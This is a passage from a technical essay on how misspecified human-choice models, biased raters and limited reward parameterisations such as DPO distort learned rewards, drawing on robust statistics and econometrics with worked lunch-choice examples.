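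Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model of the bias was often enough. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choices. So did a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, heavy discounting and a fixed planning horizon. Skalse and Abate themselves cite this study as evidence that reducing misspecification reduces the error. The result is consistent with their theorem about discount rates because the theorem lets rewards vary freely, while the study restricted them. In its random environments, only three of the ten situations carried a reward, each with four possible values, so the learner couldn't choose the extreme rewards that the theorem relies on.

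### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner that is wrong about which options a person had can infer the opposite of her actual preference. Suppose a customer's reward falls by 1 for each dollar she spends, and she always takes the cheapest lunch she sees. Today only the $12 and $15 lunches are left, so she pays $12. The learner's model wrongly lists her options as $5, $8 and $12. If it assumes Boltzmann choices and a reward proportional to price, it infers that she prefers higher prices, and more days like this strengthen that inference.

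Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of such mistakes, with 24 random cases of each, in four 20-by-20 gridworlds with patches of lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to her. A robot then inferred her reward twice, once with the right set of options and once with a wrong one. Regret was the true reward the robot lost by relying on the wrong set.

The median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake, so a wrong set usually did no damage, but the averages differed a great deal. When the best demonstration was available to the person and the robot's only error was to imagine extra options, average regret was −0.04, a slight improvement. When the best demonstration existed only in the robot's set, and that set also lacked some of the person's real options, average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. The next worst kind of mistake had an average of 0.23 and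 a maximum of 1.6.

In the worst kind, as in the lunch example, the robot can conclude that the person chose the worst of all her options, and it then infers the opposite of what she wants. In one case, she picked the better of two long routes through lava. Apart from the route she took, the robot's set contained only shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long walks.

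Adding real options to the robot's set limits the error. If the learner at the lunch counter also includes the $15 lunch, the $12 lunch is no longer the most expensive, and the best-fitting reward rises with price by about 0.15 per dollar. This estimate still has the wrong sign, but it no longer grows without limit. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set for this reason.

They also prove that the average regret is exactly zero if the person gives the same demonstration whichever set she has, and if swapping her set with the robot's gives an equally likely case. Every harmful mistake then has an equally likely counterpart that helps by the same amount. Real mistakes may be less balanced. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several.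 This mismatch alone caused a regret of 0.67.

The error in predicted behaviour can be large even when the false assumption sounds small. At the customer's true reward, the learner's model gives the $12 lunch a probability of only 0.0009. The KL divergence is about 7, which is 7,000 times its value in the example of 71% and 73%. Reversals like this are therefore consistent with a bound proportional to the divergence, but a developer can't judge the size of a modelling error by how minor the assumption sounds.

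### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

These experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly use small simulated worlds. More recent work on AI training data finds that the direction of an error often matters more than its size.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a model to predict people's ratings from the scores of several AI judges, and corrupted the ratings. Some random noise did little harm to its predictions. The model did much worse when annotators consistently rated up to two points too high or too low, and especially when they used only part of the scale. With half of the data corrupted in these ways, it explained less than 40% of the variation in ratings. Some of this damage is specific to ratings, because a rater who marks everything two points too high doesn't change the gap between two answers in a comparison.

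Comparisons also have directional errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions may share a bias on certain prompts, and that a reward model will probably learn it. If this bias raises the probability of preferring one answer from 0.50 to 0.53, the fitted reward gap shifts by 0.12.

Averaging removes such a shift only if its direction varies across comparisons. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies AI judges whose preferences differ from people's, and shows that the effect on the fitted reward depends on how the differences line up with the reward's features. Suppose people don't care about length, and a judge departs from their 50-50 split by three percentage points in every comparison. If it always favours the longer answer, the learner infers a reward of 0.12 for being longer. If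 it favours the longer answer on half of the topics and the shorter one on the rest, the learner correctly infers no preference about length. In both cases the KL divergence is 0.0018 and the curvature bound allows an error of about 0.12, but only the consistent judge causes that error.

Large reward models may make such biases worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models and their training dataset, in which several superficial features were more common in either the preferred or the rejected answers. The study suggests that the models may turn these subtle patterns into much stronger preferences. The calculation for length leaves out this effect because it assumes that the reward model reproduces the probabilities in its data.

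*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also supports the finding that a known bias does less harm. In its example, a person evaluating code overlooks a security flaw. A learner with an accurate model of her beliefs about the code can still recover her true values from her feedback.

Horter and colleagues tested a method that adjusts beta, the inverse of the noise scale, for each question. They trained on data in which three of the four responses to every question reflected a cognitive bias. Their method reached 67.6% accuracy on one dataset and 49.2% on another. Models with a fixed or random beta scored about 1.7% on the first and 9 to 10% on the second, because they had learned to predict the biased majority. Because most responses were biased, the experiment tests large departures from the standard model and does not show how quickly the error grows when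 the departure is slight.

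## How much of a learned reward comes from the assumed shape of the noise?

A learner has to assume a shape for the noise in a person's choices, so it can misjudge how much more she wants one thing than another even if she pays full attention and the noise never changes. Most learners assume the logistic curve, and this assumption sometimes materially affects the rewards they learn. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, knows of no rational justification for the logistic curve and argues that an arbitrary assumption of this kind should not materially affect the results.

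### Three curves for the same choices

Suppose a customer picks lunch B over lunch C 70% of the time, and lunch A over lunch C 99% of the time. Each link function uses its own formula to turn a share p into a gap. The gap is ln(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic curve. For the normal curve, which Thurstone used, it is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the Cauchy curve, it is tan(π(p − 0.5)). Cauchy noise is usually small but occasionally enormous, so a person with this noise still makes some mistakes when the gap is huge.

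| Link function | B–C gap | A–C gap | Ratio | Chance of A worth a sure B | Predicted share of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 4.60 | 5.4 | 18% | 97.7% |
| Normal | 0.52 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 23% | 96.4% |
| Cauchy | 0.73 | 31.8 | 44 | 2% | 99.0% |

The gaps in different rows are in different units, so only the ratios are comparable, and they determine which gambles an assistant will accept for the customer. The fifth column refers to the mystery bag, which here contains A with the stated chance and C otherwise. If the bag contains A 5% of the time, an assistant that assumes Cauchy noise will swap a sure B for it. But if the customer's noise is logistic, that swap lowers her expected reward by 13% of the difference in reward between C and A.

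With these three options, only the predictions in the last column can be used to test the curves. Over 100 choices between A and B, A would lose about 2.3 times under the logistic curve, 3.6 times under the normal curve and once under the Cauchy curve. Even with exact values for the 70% and the 99%, the learner would need about 1,900 comparisons of A with B to tell the logistic curve from the normal one with a 5% risk of error either way, and about 1,000 to tell the logistic curve from the Cauchy one. In practice, the learner will have only estimates of those values. If the true share of A over C is 98.5% instead of 99%, the logistic curve predicts that A beats B 96.6% of the time, which is close to the 96.4% that the normal curve predicts from 99%.

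The curve matters much less when choices are closer to even. The next table gives the ratio of the two gaps for other pairs of shares.

| Shares of B and A over C | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 60% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 70% and 90% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 70% and 99% | 5.4 | 4.4 | 44 |
| 70% and 99.9% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 438 |

Smoothness helps in the top row because any smooth curve with a positive slope at a gap of zero is nearly straight close to that point. The gap there is therefore nearly proportional to how far the share is above 50%. The relative sizes of the gaps come from the data near indifference, but largely from the assumed curve in saturation.

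With the right scaling, the logistic and normal curves never differ by more than one percentage point. By the standard of Skalse and Abate, replacing one with the other is a small misspecification. It still changes the ratio by about a fifth when A beats C 99% of the time, and by more than a quarter at 99.9%. The reward error is also small by their measure, the STARC distance, which is 0.02 between the logistic and normal rewards in the first table and 0.08 between the logistic and Cauchy rewards. All three curves make A by far the best lunch, and that largely determines how policies are ranked.

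### When the order survives

All three curves also rank A above B and B above C, as would any rising curve that gives 50% at a gap of zero. With such a curve, an option that wins more than half of its comparisons with another must have the higher reward, and if two options are each compared with the same third option, the one that wins more often must have the higher reward.

A learner can get the order of the options wrong if it has to add up a chain of gaps. Suppose the customer's noise follows the normal curve. She picks soup over salad 88.5% of the time, and salad over crackers 88.5% of the time. Each gap is 1.2, so soup is 2.4 above crackers. She picks a sandwich over crackers 98.9% of the time, a gap of 2.3, so she likes soup slightly better than the sandwich. A learner that assumes the logistic curve estimates the two smaller gaps at 2.04 each, which puts soup 4.08 above crackers.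 It estimates the large gap at 4.52, so it ranks the sandwich first. More data on these three pairs won't reveal the mistake, because the logistic model fits all three percentages exactly, but a direct comparison of soup with the sandwich would.

### When a wrong curve still gives the right weights

For reward models that score answers from shared features, the statistics of the 1980s has some good news. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and length, and the person's choices depend on the features only through that sum. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, and Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, found conditions under which a learner with the wrong link function still recovers the weights, apart from a common multiple. All trade-offs between features then come out right.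 Li and Duan name three crucial conditions:

1. The penalty that the learner minimises is convex in the predicted gap. The usual penalty, −ln p, is convex for both the logistic and the normal curve.
2. The average penalty has a proper minimum. It has none under complete separation, when some set of weights predicts every choice.
3. Among comparisons with the same true gap, the average of any other weighted sum of the features is a straight-line function of that gap.

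The third condition holds if the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, or any other distribution whose contours of equal density are ellipses.

Suppose we take any candidate set of weights and replace its predicted gap in each comparison with its average prediction over all comparisons that have the same true gap. This cannot increase the average penalty, because the penalty is convex and her choices depend only on the true gap. By the third condition, the averaged prediction is a multiple of the true gap plus a constant. Some multiple of the true weights therefore fits at least as well as the candidate.

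That leaves open whether the multiple is positive. A multiple of zero would lead the learner to conclude that no feature matters, and a negative one would reverse every preference. Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, point out that neither of the earlier papers ruled out these cases, and prove that the multiple is positive. Their proof requires further conditions, including that the noise has a median of zero and that at least one feature can take any value. The noise may vary between comparisons, as long as it depends on the features only through the true gap.

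Annotators who answer 10% of comparisons at random have a different link function, so this theorem covers them. Earlier, such random answers made the learner's estimates of two very different gaps almost equal. But if the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, random answers shrink all the weights by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

But the condition on the features fails in the example of A, B and C, where the only feature of a lunch is which lunch it is. It is also unlikely to hold exactly for text, because an answer is either correct or not, either contains an apology or doesn't, and a few answers are far longer than the rest. Ruud conceded, as Cramer quotes him, that the assumption is "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Neural networks raise a further difficulty because they learn their features during training, whereas the theorem takes the features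 as given.

Statisticians can sometimes restore the condition by weighting the comparisons so that the weighted features look normal. Small violations of the condition may also do little harm. Duan and Li (1991), in *Slicing Regression*, bound the error of a method that assumes no link function and find that the error is small when the contours are nearly elliptical. However, Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, warns that misspecified choice models usually converge to the wrong values. The "robust" margins of error that researchers often report are then of little use, because they are centered on the wrong value.

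Cramer tested the logistic model in simulations with two independent features, each with a true weight of 1. The average estimate of the first weight was 1.01 with logistic noise, 0.96 with normal noise, 1.03 with a heavier-tailed noise, and 0.84 in an extreme case where the noise took only two values. The feature's average effect on the probability of a choice stayed between 0.12 and 0.13. Cramer concludes that logistic analyses are quite robust. But both features were normally distributed, so the theorem already guaranteed the right ratio between the weights. The simulations don't test features with less convenient distributions, which real answers have.

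### A parallel dispute about happiness

Economists have argued over a similar problem in surveys that ask people how happy they are. The possible answers are "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and nobody knows the curve that turns a feeling into an answer. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such answers almost never reveal which of two groups is happier on average. They show that even if happiness follows a bell curve within each group, as the standard method assumes, the ranking is secure only if both groups have exactly the same spread.

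Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. Now replace everyone's happiness h with exp(h). Everyone keeps the same rank and would still give the same survey answer, but the averages become 4.5 and 6.9, so the second group is now happier on average. Bond and Lang report that several well-known findings depend on this choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution, including whether American men have become happier relative to women.

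A policy's value is also an average, so a learned reward can likewise rank all outcomes correctly and still rank policies wrongly.

In reply, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that reversals are possible but argue that most of them require people to use the scale very unevenly. One example is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth does not make people happier in the long run. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of income per head went with a fall of 5.4 percentage points in the share of "very happy" people and 2.5 points in the share of "not too happy" people. If the steps between the three answers are equal, average happiness fell by 0.028 for each such rise in income. This fall becomes a rise if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy"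 is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". The reversal is possible only because growth went with fewer people at both ends of the scale; if everyone had moved in the same direction, the sign would be the same whatever the sizes of the steps.

Kaiser and Vendrik add that even if the upper step counts for nothing, the resulting rise in happiness is not statistically significant. (The original fall was not significant either.)

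In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) have since checked how common the problem is. Their experiments on how people use response scales found only mild unevenness. They then reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with about 28,000 estimates. About 60% of the results can change sign if any rising curve is allowed, and about 25% can if the curves are no more uneven than the experiments make plausible. Relative sizes were much more fragile than signs. For example, the estimated income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially even among plausible curves.

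These results match the three-curve example, in which the order was much more reliable than the ratios. They also suggest that evidence about the curve is worth collecting, since it more than halved the share of results in doubt. Response times could provide such evidence.

### Noise in the wrong place

A learner can also apply the right curve to the wrong quantity. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A common formula gives m dollars a utility of m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω measures how much the person dislikes risk. People with an ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone else prefers the $5. Economists usually apply the logistic curve to the difference in utility. With a noise scale of 1, this gives the following probabilities.

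| ω | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.44 |

Beyond an ω of about 0.75, the model predicts that people who dislike risk more will gamble more often. A higher ω shrinks the difference in utility between the two options while the noise stays the same size, so the probability of gambling moves back towards 50%. A person who gambles 33% of the time could have an ω of 0.32 or of 2, and more data on this choice would not show which. So under this model, we may not be able to tell even which of two people dislikes risk more.

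Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises whenever independent noise of a fixed size is added to the standard utility formulas, not just with the logistic curve. They recommend adding the noise to ω instead, so that a person is somewhat more cautious on some days than on others. The probability of gambling then always falls as her typical ω rises. In data from 253 people, moving the noise raised the estimated ω from 0.66 to 0.75, and from 1.46 to 1.87 for the most cautious people. Estimates of impatience from the same experiment hardly changed, at 0.27 and 0.26, so the placement of the noise does not always matter.

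The noise may also depend on how researchers ask the question. They can offer someone a choice between a gamble and a sure payment, or ask her to state the payment she considers as good as the gamble. In experiments, people usually look more cautious when they choose than when they state values. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce this pattern if one method is noisier than the other. It therefore doesn't follow that people lack stable preferences, as some researchers have concluded, or that one method is biased, as others have.

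Suppose the sure payment is $12. Four people in ten value the gamble so far below $12 that they favour the payment whether they are asked to choose or to state a value. The other six value it at $12.50. When they choose, their noise has a standard deviation of $4, so they take the payment 45% of the time. When they state a value, the standard deviation is $0.25, so they name a figure below $12 only 2% of the time. Overall, 67% of choices favour the payment but only 41% of stated values do, although nobody's preference has changed.

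O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of these two percentages could come from stable preferences. Of 323 earlier experiments, 45% fell outside the allowed region under their strictest assumptions, and only 20% did so by more than chance could explain. For 424 newer experiments, the figures were 23% and 12%.

The newer experiments recorded choices and stated values from the same people, which allows a sharper test. When it assumes that both preferences and noise follow the normal curve, this test rejects stable preferences in about 80% of the 84 groups tested. But people looked more cautious when choosing than when stating values in only about half of the groups, and less cautious in the rest. Of the tests, this one finds the most instability, but it also assumes the most about the shape of the noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that a rejection may mean that preferences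 are unstable or that the assumptions about noise are wrong.

### What a wrong model converges to

As the data grow, maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the person's behaviour. For comparisons, this divergence is an average over pairs of options, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The proportions don't matter in the long run if the Bradley-Terry model is right, because one reward fits every pair perfectly, but if the model is wrong, the learned reward depends on which pairs the developer collected.

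Suppose the noise in the customer's choices among the three lunches follows the normal curve, and B beats C 70% of the time, A beats C 99% and A beats B 96.4%. The true ratio of the A–C gap to the B–C gap is then 4.4. A logistic learner with unlimited data on two of the three pairs gets the following results.

| Pairs in the data | Learned ratio | Chance of A worth a sure B |
|---|---|---|
| A–C and B–C | 5.4 | 18% |
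| A–B and B–C | 4.9 | 20% |
| A–B and A–C | 3.5 | 28% |

With data on all three pairs, the learner has to compromise, and the pair with the most comparisons has the most influence.

How often each pair is compared can also change which option gets the highest learned reward. In the earlier example of uneven attention, B got the highest learned reward when all pairs were compared equally often, although the customer wanted A most. If A and B are compared ten times as often as the other pairs, the learned rewards become 0.34 for A, 0.26 for B and 0 for C, which is the right order. A overtakes B when the two are compared about twice as often as the other pairs.

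A reward model can also fit its data well without measuring what people want. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model can exactly represent data in which every preferred answer comes from a strong chatbot and every rejected answer from a weak one, if the two are drawn independently for each prompt. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the strong chatbot's probability of writing it divided by the weak one's. If the strong chatbot writes a certain answer 4% of the time and the weak one 1% of the time, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. This score describes how the two chatbots differ, and it measures what people want only if the strong chatbot's tendencies match their preferences.

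### Reversed preferences from clean data

The learner can go wrong even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because it may be unable to express the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, find this defect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which defines the reward using the chatbot's own probabilities. An answer's implied reward is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began, plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. Here τ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot. A chatbot has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible answers, so it can express only some rewards.

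Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a chatbot that gives them in the proportions exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, where θ is its only adjustable number. The chatbot starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first answer more common and the second less common, so the implied rewards always have the form x, −x and 0. The true rewards don't fit this form, whatever constant one adds to them.

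Suppose the chatbot is trained on unlimited, accurate comparisons, nearly all of them between the first and third answers. People prefer the first, whose true reward is higher by 1, and DPO matches that gap by setting x to 1. The implied reward of the second answer is then −1, although it is the best of the three. With τ = 10, the trained chatbot gives the first answer 36.7% of the time, the second 30.1% and the third 33.2%, and the average reward falls from its value before training to 1.97. With a weaker penalty of τ = 1, it falls to 1.85.

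DPO moves θ in the right direction if most comparisons are instead between the first and second answers, or if all three pairs are equally common. The reversal requires comparisons of the first and third answers to be about 3.7 times as common as those of each other pair. The smooth choice model describes these people perfectly, so it does not cause the reversal. The older two-stage method would avoid the reversal if its reward model could represent all three rewards, because it would then give the second answer the highest reward and lower θ.

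Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives the learner an extra adjustable number for each answer in the data. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the chatbot cannot express, and a restriction keeps them from changing the policy that the two-stage method would choose. In one test, they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on a public set of preferences and tested it on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It answered 25% correctly before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from the benchmark itself, the scores were 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. The gains fit the theory, but the true reward behind the training preferences is unknown, so the tests can't show how many reversed preferences the method corrected.

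## Does robust statistics show a conflict between learning and robustness?

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied how far an estimate can drift when the data depart slightly from the assumed model. One of their theorems resembles the strong form of the fragility claim. Under the theorem's conditions, no estimator can both find the right answer and withstand small disturbances. The theorem applies only when an arbitrarily small change in the data distribution can make the right answer jump. Without such a jump, learning and robustness often improve together.

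### What statisticians want from an estimator

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess. It is *consistent* if the guess approaches the true value as data accumulate, and *efficient* if its guesses vary as little as possible for a given amount of data.

Hampel defined *qualitative robustness* in 1971 for data that should follow a distribution P but actually follow a nearby distribution Q. An estimator is qualitatively robust if, for every P and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that whenever Q is within δ of P, the distribution of its estimates under Q is within ε of their distribution under P, whatever the sample size. Hable explains in *Robustness versus consistency in ill-posed statistical problems* that a small disturbance here can be either a slight error in many observations, such as rounding, or a gross error in a few.

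### Mean, median and Huber's compromise

Suppose the customer who ladles out her own soup has an ideal of 0.5 litres, and her servings follow the same bell curve as before, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 lunches, the mean is typically off from her ideal by 0.02 litres and the median by 0.025. The median's efficiency is 64%, so it takes about 157 lunches to be as accurate as the mean is with 100. But if someone types 50 instead of 0.5 for one lunch, the mean roughly doubles, to 1 litre, while the median typically moves by no more than a few thousandths of a litre.

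In 1964, Huber proposed an estimator between the mean and the median. It treats observations near the centre as the mean does, but limits the influence of any observation more than k standard deviations away. A very large k gives the mean, and a very small k gives the median. *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) reports that k = 1.345 gives 95% efficiency for normally distributed errors, so Huber's estimator needs about 105 lunches to be as precise as the mean is with 100. The typing error moves Huber's estimate by only about 0.003 litres.

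Even this small loss of efficiency depends on the noise being normal. *Template Matching and Change Point Detection by M-estimation* (2020) calls the usual argument for treating Huber's estimator as a compromise "in general flimsy", because it amounts to assuming normal noise. Under Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median is the most efficient estimator in large samples, and the mean has twice its variance. The median is also more resistant to typing errors.

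But the mean is more stable than the median when every observation is slightly off, as when a jittery scale misreads every amount. *Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (2025) derives a lower limit on an unbiased estimator's *sensitivity*, meaning its average squared response to tiny nudges in the data. Nudges largely cancel in the mean, whose sensitivity is 1/n for n observations. The median of an odd number of observations is the middle one, including its full nudge, so its sensitivity is 1 however large n is.

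Jaffe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger–Kantorovich geometry*, derive the tradeoff between an estimator's variance and its sensitivity. With Laplace noise, their formula allows an estimator with 28% lower variance than the mean and only 17% higher sensitivity. Huber's estimators reach at least about 95% of the best possible performance, however one weighs the two goals. Jaffe and colleagues also prove that, among estimators that achieve the lowest variance in large samples, maximum likelihood has the lowest sensitivity. A learner that uses maximum likelihood is therefore no more sensitive than that accuracy requires.

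How much accuracy an estimator must give up to be stable also depends on whether it must be stable in the worst case or only on average. An estimator that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless, so Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) study how accurate an estimator can be under a given stability requirement in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*. They find that average-case stability restricts accuracy much less than worst-case stability does, and that the gap varies substantially between problems. The disagreement between Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate partly reflects this distinction between the worst case and the average case.

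Robust statistics can replace a mean with a median, but there is no equivalent option when the data are repeated choices between soup and another lunch. A choice can only be switched from one lunch to the other, and switching 1% of the choices moves the share of soup by at most one percentage point. If the link function and noise scale are fixed, every consistent learner must, given enough data, infer the same reward gap from that share. Its robustness therefore depends on how much the gap changes when the share changes.

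### When no estimator is both consistent and robust

A quantity depends *continuously* on the data distribution if small enough changes in the distribution always make small changes in the quantity. If it doesn't, estimating it is an ill-posed problem. No estimator for an ill-posed problem can be both consistent and qualitatively robust. This follows from Hampel's theorem, which Cuevas extended in 1988 to estimates that are whole functions.

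If the quantity jumps at P, there are distributions Q as close to P as we like for which the right answer differs from the right answer for P by at least some fixed amount. With enough data, a consistent estimator gets close to the right answer for whichever distribution the data came from, so its estimates from P and from Q are far apart even though P and Q are almost the same. This happens however small δ is, so the estimator isn't robust.

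For example, suppose customers arrive at the lunch counter evenly throughout an hour. In a second scenario, they arrive only during even-numbered seconds, at twice the rate. Moving half of the arrivals by one second turns the first pattern into the second, so a slightly inaccurate clock could hide the difference. But the curve of arrival rates is flat in the first case and alternates between zero and double that rate in the second. Shorter intervals make the two patterns even more alike without bringing the curves any closer. Cuevas proved that estimating such a curve is an ill-posed problem at every distribution if the curve may have any shape.

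The conflict depends on requiring one δ for all sample sizes. With only 50 arrivals, no sensible estimator would distinguish the two patterns. Hable suggests letting δ shrink as the sample grows, and some methods can meet this weaker requirement while remaining consistent. It still protects any particular dataset against small enough errors, but the size of the errors it tolerates may shrink toward zero as the sample grows.

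Another way to avoid the conflict is to estimate something easier. Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, study a method that fits a flexible curve to data and adds a penalty for complexity. They prove that the method is qualitatively robust under mild conditions if the strength of the penalty is fixed. But the fitted curve then approaches the best penalised curve, which generally differs from the true one. If the penalty shrinks to zero as the data grow, the method is no longer robust, and all the proofs they knew of that the method is consistent for arbitrary distributions relied on a shrinking penalty.

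A penalty has the same effect on an inferred reward gap. Suppose the learner adds 0.01 times the squared gap to its average penalty of −ln p, with a noise scale of 1. When the share of soup rises from 99% to 100%, the inferred gap rises from 2.69 to 2.82. Without the added penalty, it would rise from 4.6 to infinity. But if the true share is 99%, the true gap is 4.6, and no amount of data will bring the penalised estimate to that value.

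### When a reward depends continuously on choices

With finitely many comparisons, the data distribution is a list of choice frequencies. The theorem's conclusion then depends on whether the map from these frequencies to the reward is continuous. Continuity depends in turn on how one measures distance between rewards and which rewards one allows.

Under the plain distance, the formula that turns the share in a single comparison into a gap is continuous at every share strictly between 0 and 1, so Hampel's theorem creates no conflict between learning and robustness for any finite gap. A learner that applies this formula to the observed share is consistent and qualitatively robust.

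This guarantee is limited because Hampel's definition lets δ depend on the true distribution. Suppose s is 1 and the error must stay below 0.5. If the gap is 1, keeping the share within 8.6 percentage points of its true value is enough. If the gap is 10, the share must stay within about 0.002 percentage points. No single δ works for all gaps, so passing Hampel's test doesn't rule out the fragility near certainty described earlier.

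The STARC distance does produce a jump at indifference. With two lunch options, it distinguishes only three rewards: preferring soup, preferring the sandwich, and being indifferent. Suppose one customer is indifferent and picks soup 50% of the time, while another slightly prefers soup and picks it 50.5% of the time. After 100 lunches, the observed share is typically off by five percentage points, so any learner gives nearly the same range of answers for both customers. After a million lunches, it is typically off by only 0.05 points, and a consistent learner will tell the two apart. With even more lunches, the learner can also tell a share of 50.001% from 50%, so no δ is small enough for every sample size.

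If the learner reports indifference whenever the share is between 45% and 55%, its answer still jumps, but at those two shares instead.

The jump disappears when the earlier compactness argument applies, because the allowed rewards then exclude near-indifference. That argument also gives one δ that works for every allowed reward, which is more than Hampel required.

Reward models for chatbots are further from this safe case. Hable observes that problems with a fixed, finite list of unknown numbers are usually well-posed, while problems that ask for an unrestricted function often aren't. A reward for every possible answer is close to an unrestricted function. Suppose one comparison in 10,000 pits an answer with a rare phrase against one without it, and people don't care about the phrase. If a faulty script always records the answer with the phrase as the winner, only about one record in 20,000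 changes. But if the learner is flexible enough to give the phrase its own reward, raising that reward always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. Training the chatbot on the learned reward would then push it to use the phrase everywhere. A rarer phrase would lead to an equally large error with even fewer changed records.

Asking only for good predictions does not always avoid this. Hable also states a version of the theorem for regression: if the problem is ill-posed, no estimator can have prediction losses that both approach the best possible and resist small disturbances. (Bayesian statistics has a related weakness, known as Bayesian brittleness, in which tiny changes to the assumed model can swing the conclusions widely.)

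### The modulus of continuity

Continuity is a yes-or-no property, but a developer needs to know how large the error can get. Suppose 5% of the recorded choices have been replaced, and nobody knows which ones. One customer really picks soup 70% of the time and another 75.3%. If every replacement is soup in the first customer's record and a sandwich in the second's, both records show 71.5% soup. More data won't distinguish the customers, because the two contaminated distributions are identical. The table shows two other pairs that 5% contamination can make identical, with s = 1.

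| True shares of soup | Share in both records | True gaps | Difference in gap | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.4% and 52.6% | 50% | −0.11 and 0.11 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 70% and 75.3% | 71.5% | 0.85 and 1.11 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 94% and 99.3% | 94.3% | 2.75 and 4.90 | 2.15 | 0 |

Whatever gap the learner reports, it must be wrong about one customer in each pair by at least half the difference between their gaps. The *modulus of continuity* is the largest distance between two allowed rewards that contamination of a given size can make indistinguishable. For 5% contamination, the modulus in the plain distance is about 2.2 if gaps must lie between −5 and 5, and infinite if they can have any size. In the STARC distance, it is 1 unless the allowed rewards exclude near-indifference.

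When a share ε of the data is contaminated, two distributions can become identical if the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most ε/(1 − ε). *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) uses this fact to prove a general lower bound. Up to a constant factor, the worst-case error of any estimator is at least the larger of the modulus and the ordinary error without contamination. The paper describes the modulus as the price of robustness.

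In many problems, some estimator achieves this bound. The smallest possible squared error in estimating the centre of a d-dimensional bell curve from n observations is proportional to the larger of d/n and ε². With 10,000 observations, the two terms are equal at 1% bad data in one dimension and at 10% in 100 dimensions. Contamination below these levels increases the error by at most a constant factor, so the estimator still learns at the usual rate.

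Tukey's median achieves this rate. It is the most central point in the data, meaning the point that maximizes the smallest number of observations that any plane through it leaves on one side. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is also accurate on clean data and resists outliers, but its guarantee is worse. With 100 dimensions, 10,000 observations and 10% contamination, the worst-case squared error is of order 1 for the separate medians and 0.01 for Tukey's. On clean data, the two learn at the same rate, so Tukey's extra robustness does not worsen the rate. However, Tukey's median is hard to compute in high dimensions, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024).

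*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015), by the same three statisticians, extends the result to many other problems. Their estimator runs a tournament between candidate distributions. For each pair, it finds the outcomes that the first candidate makes more probable than the second does, and checks which candidate better predicts how often those outcomes occur. The candidate with the most wins becomes the estimate. This works without knowing how much of the data is bad. If one measures error by how much the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones, then under mild conditions no estimator has a better worst-case rate.

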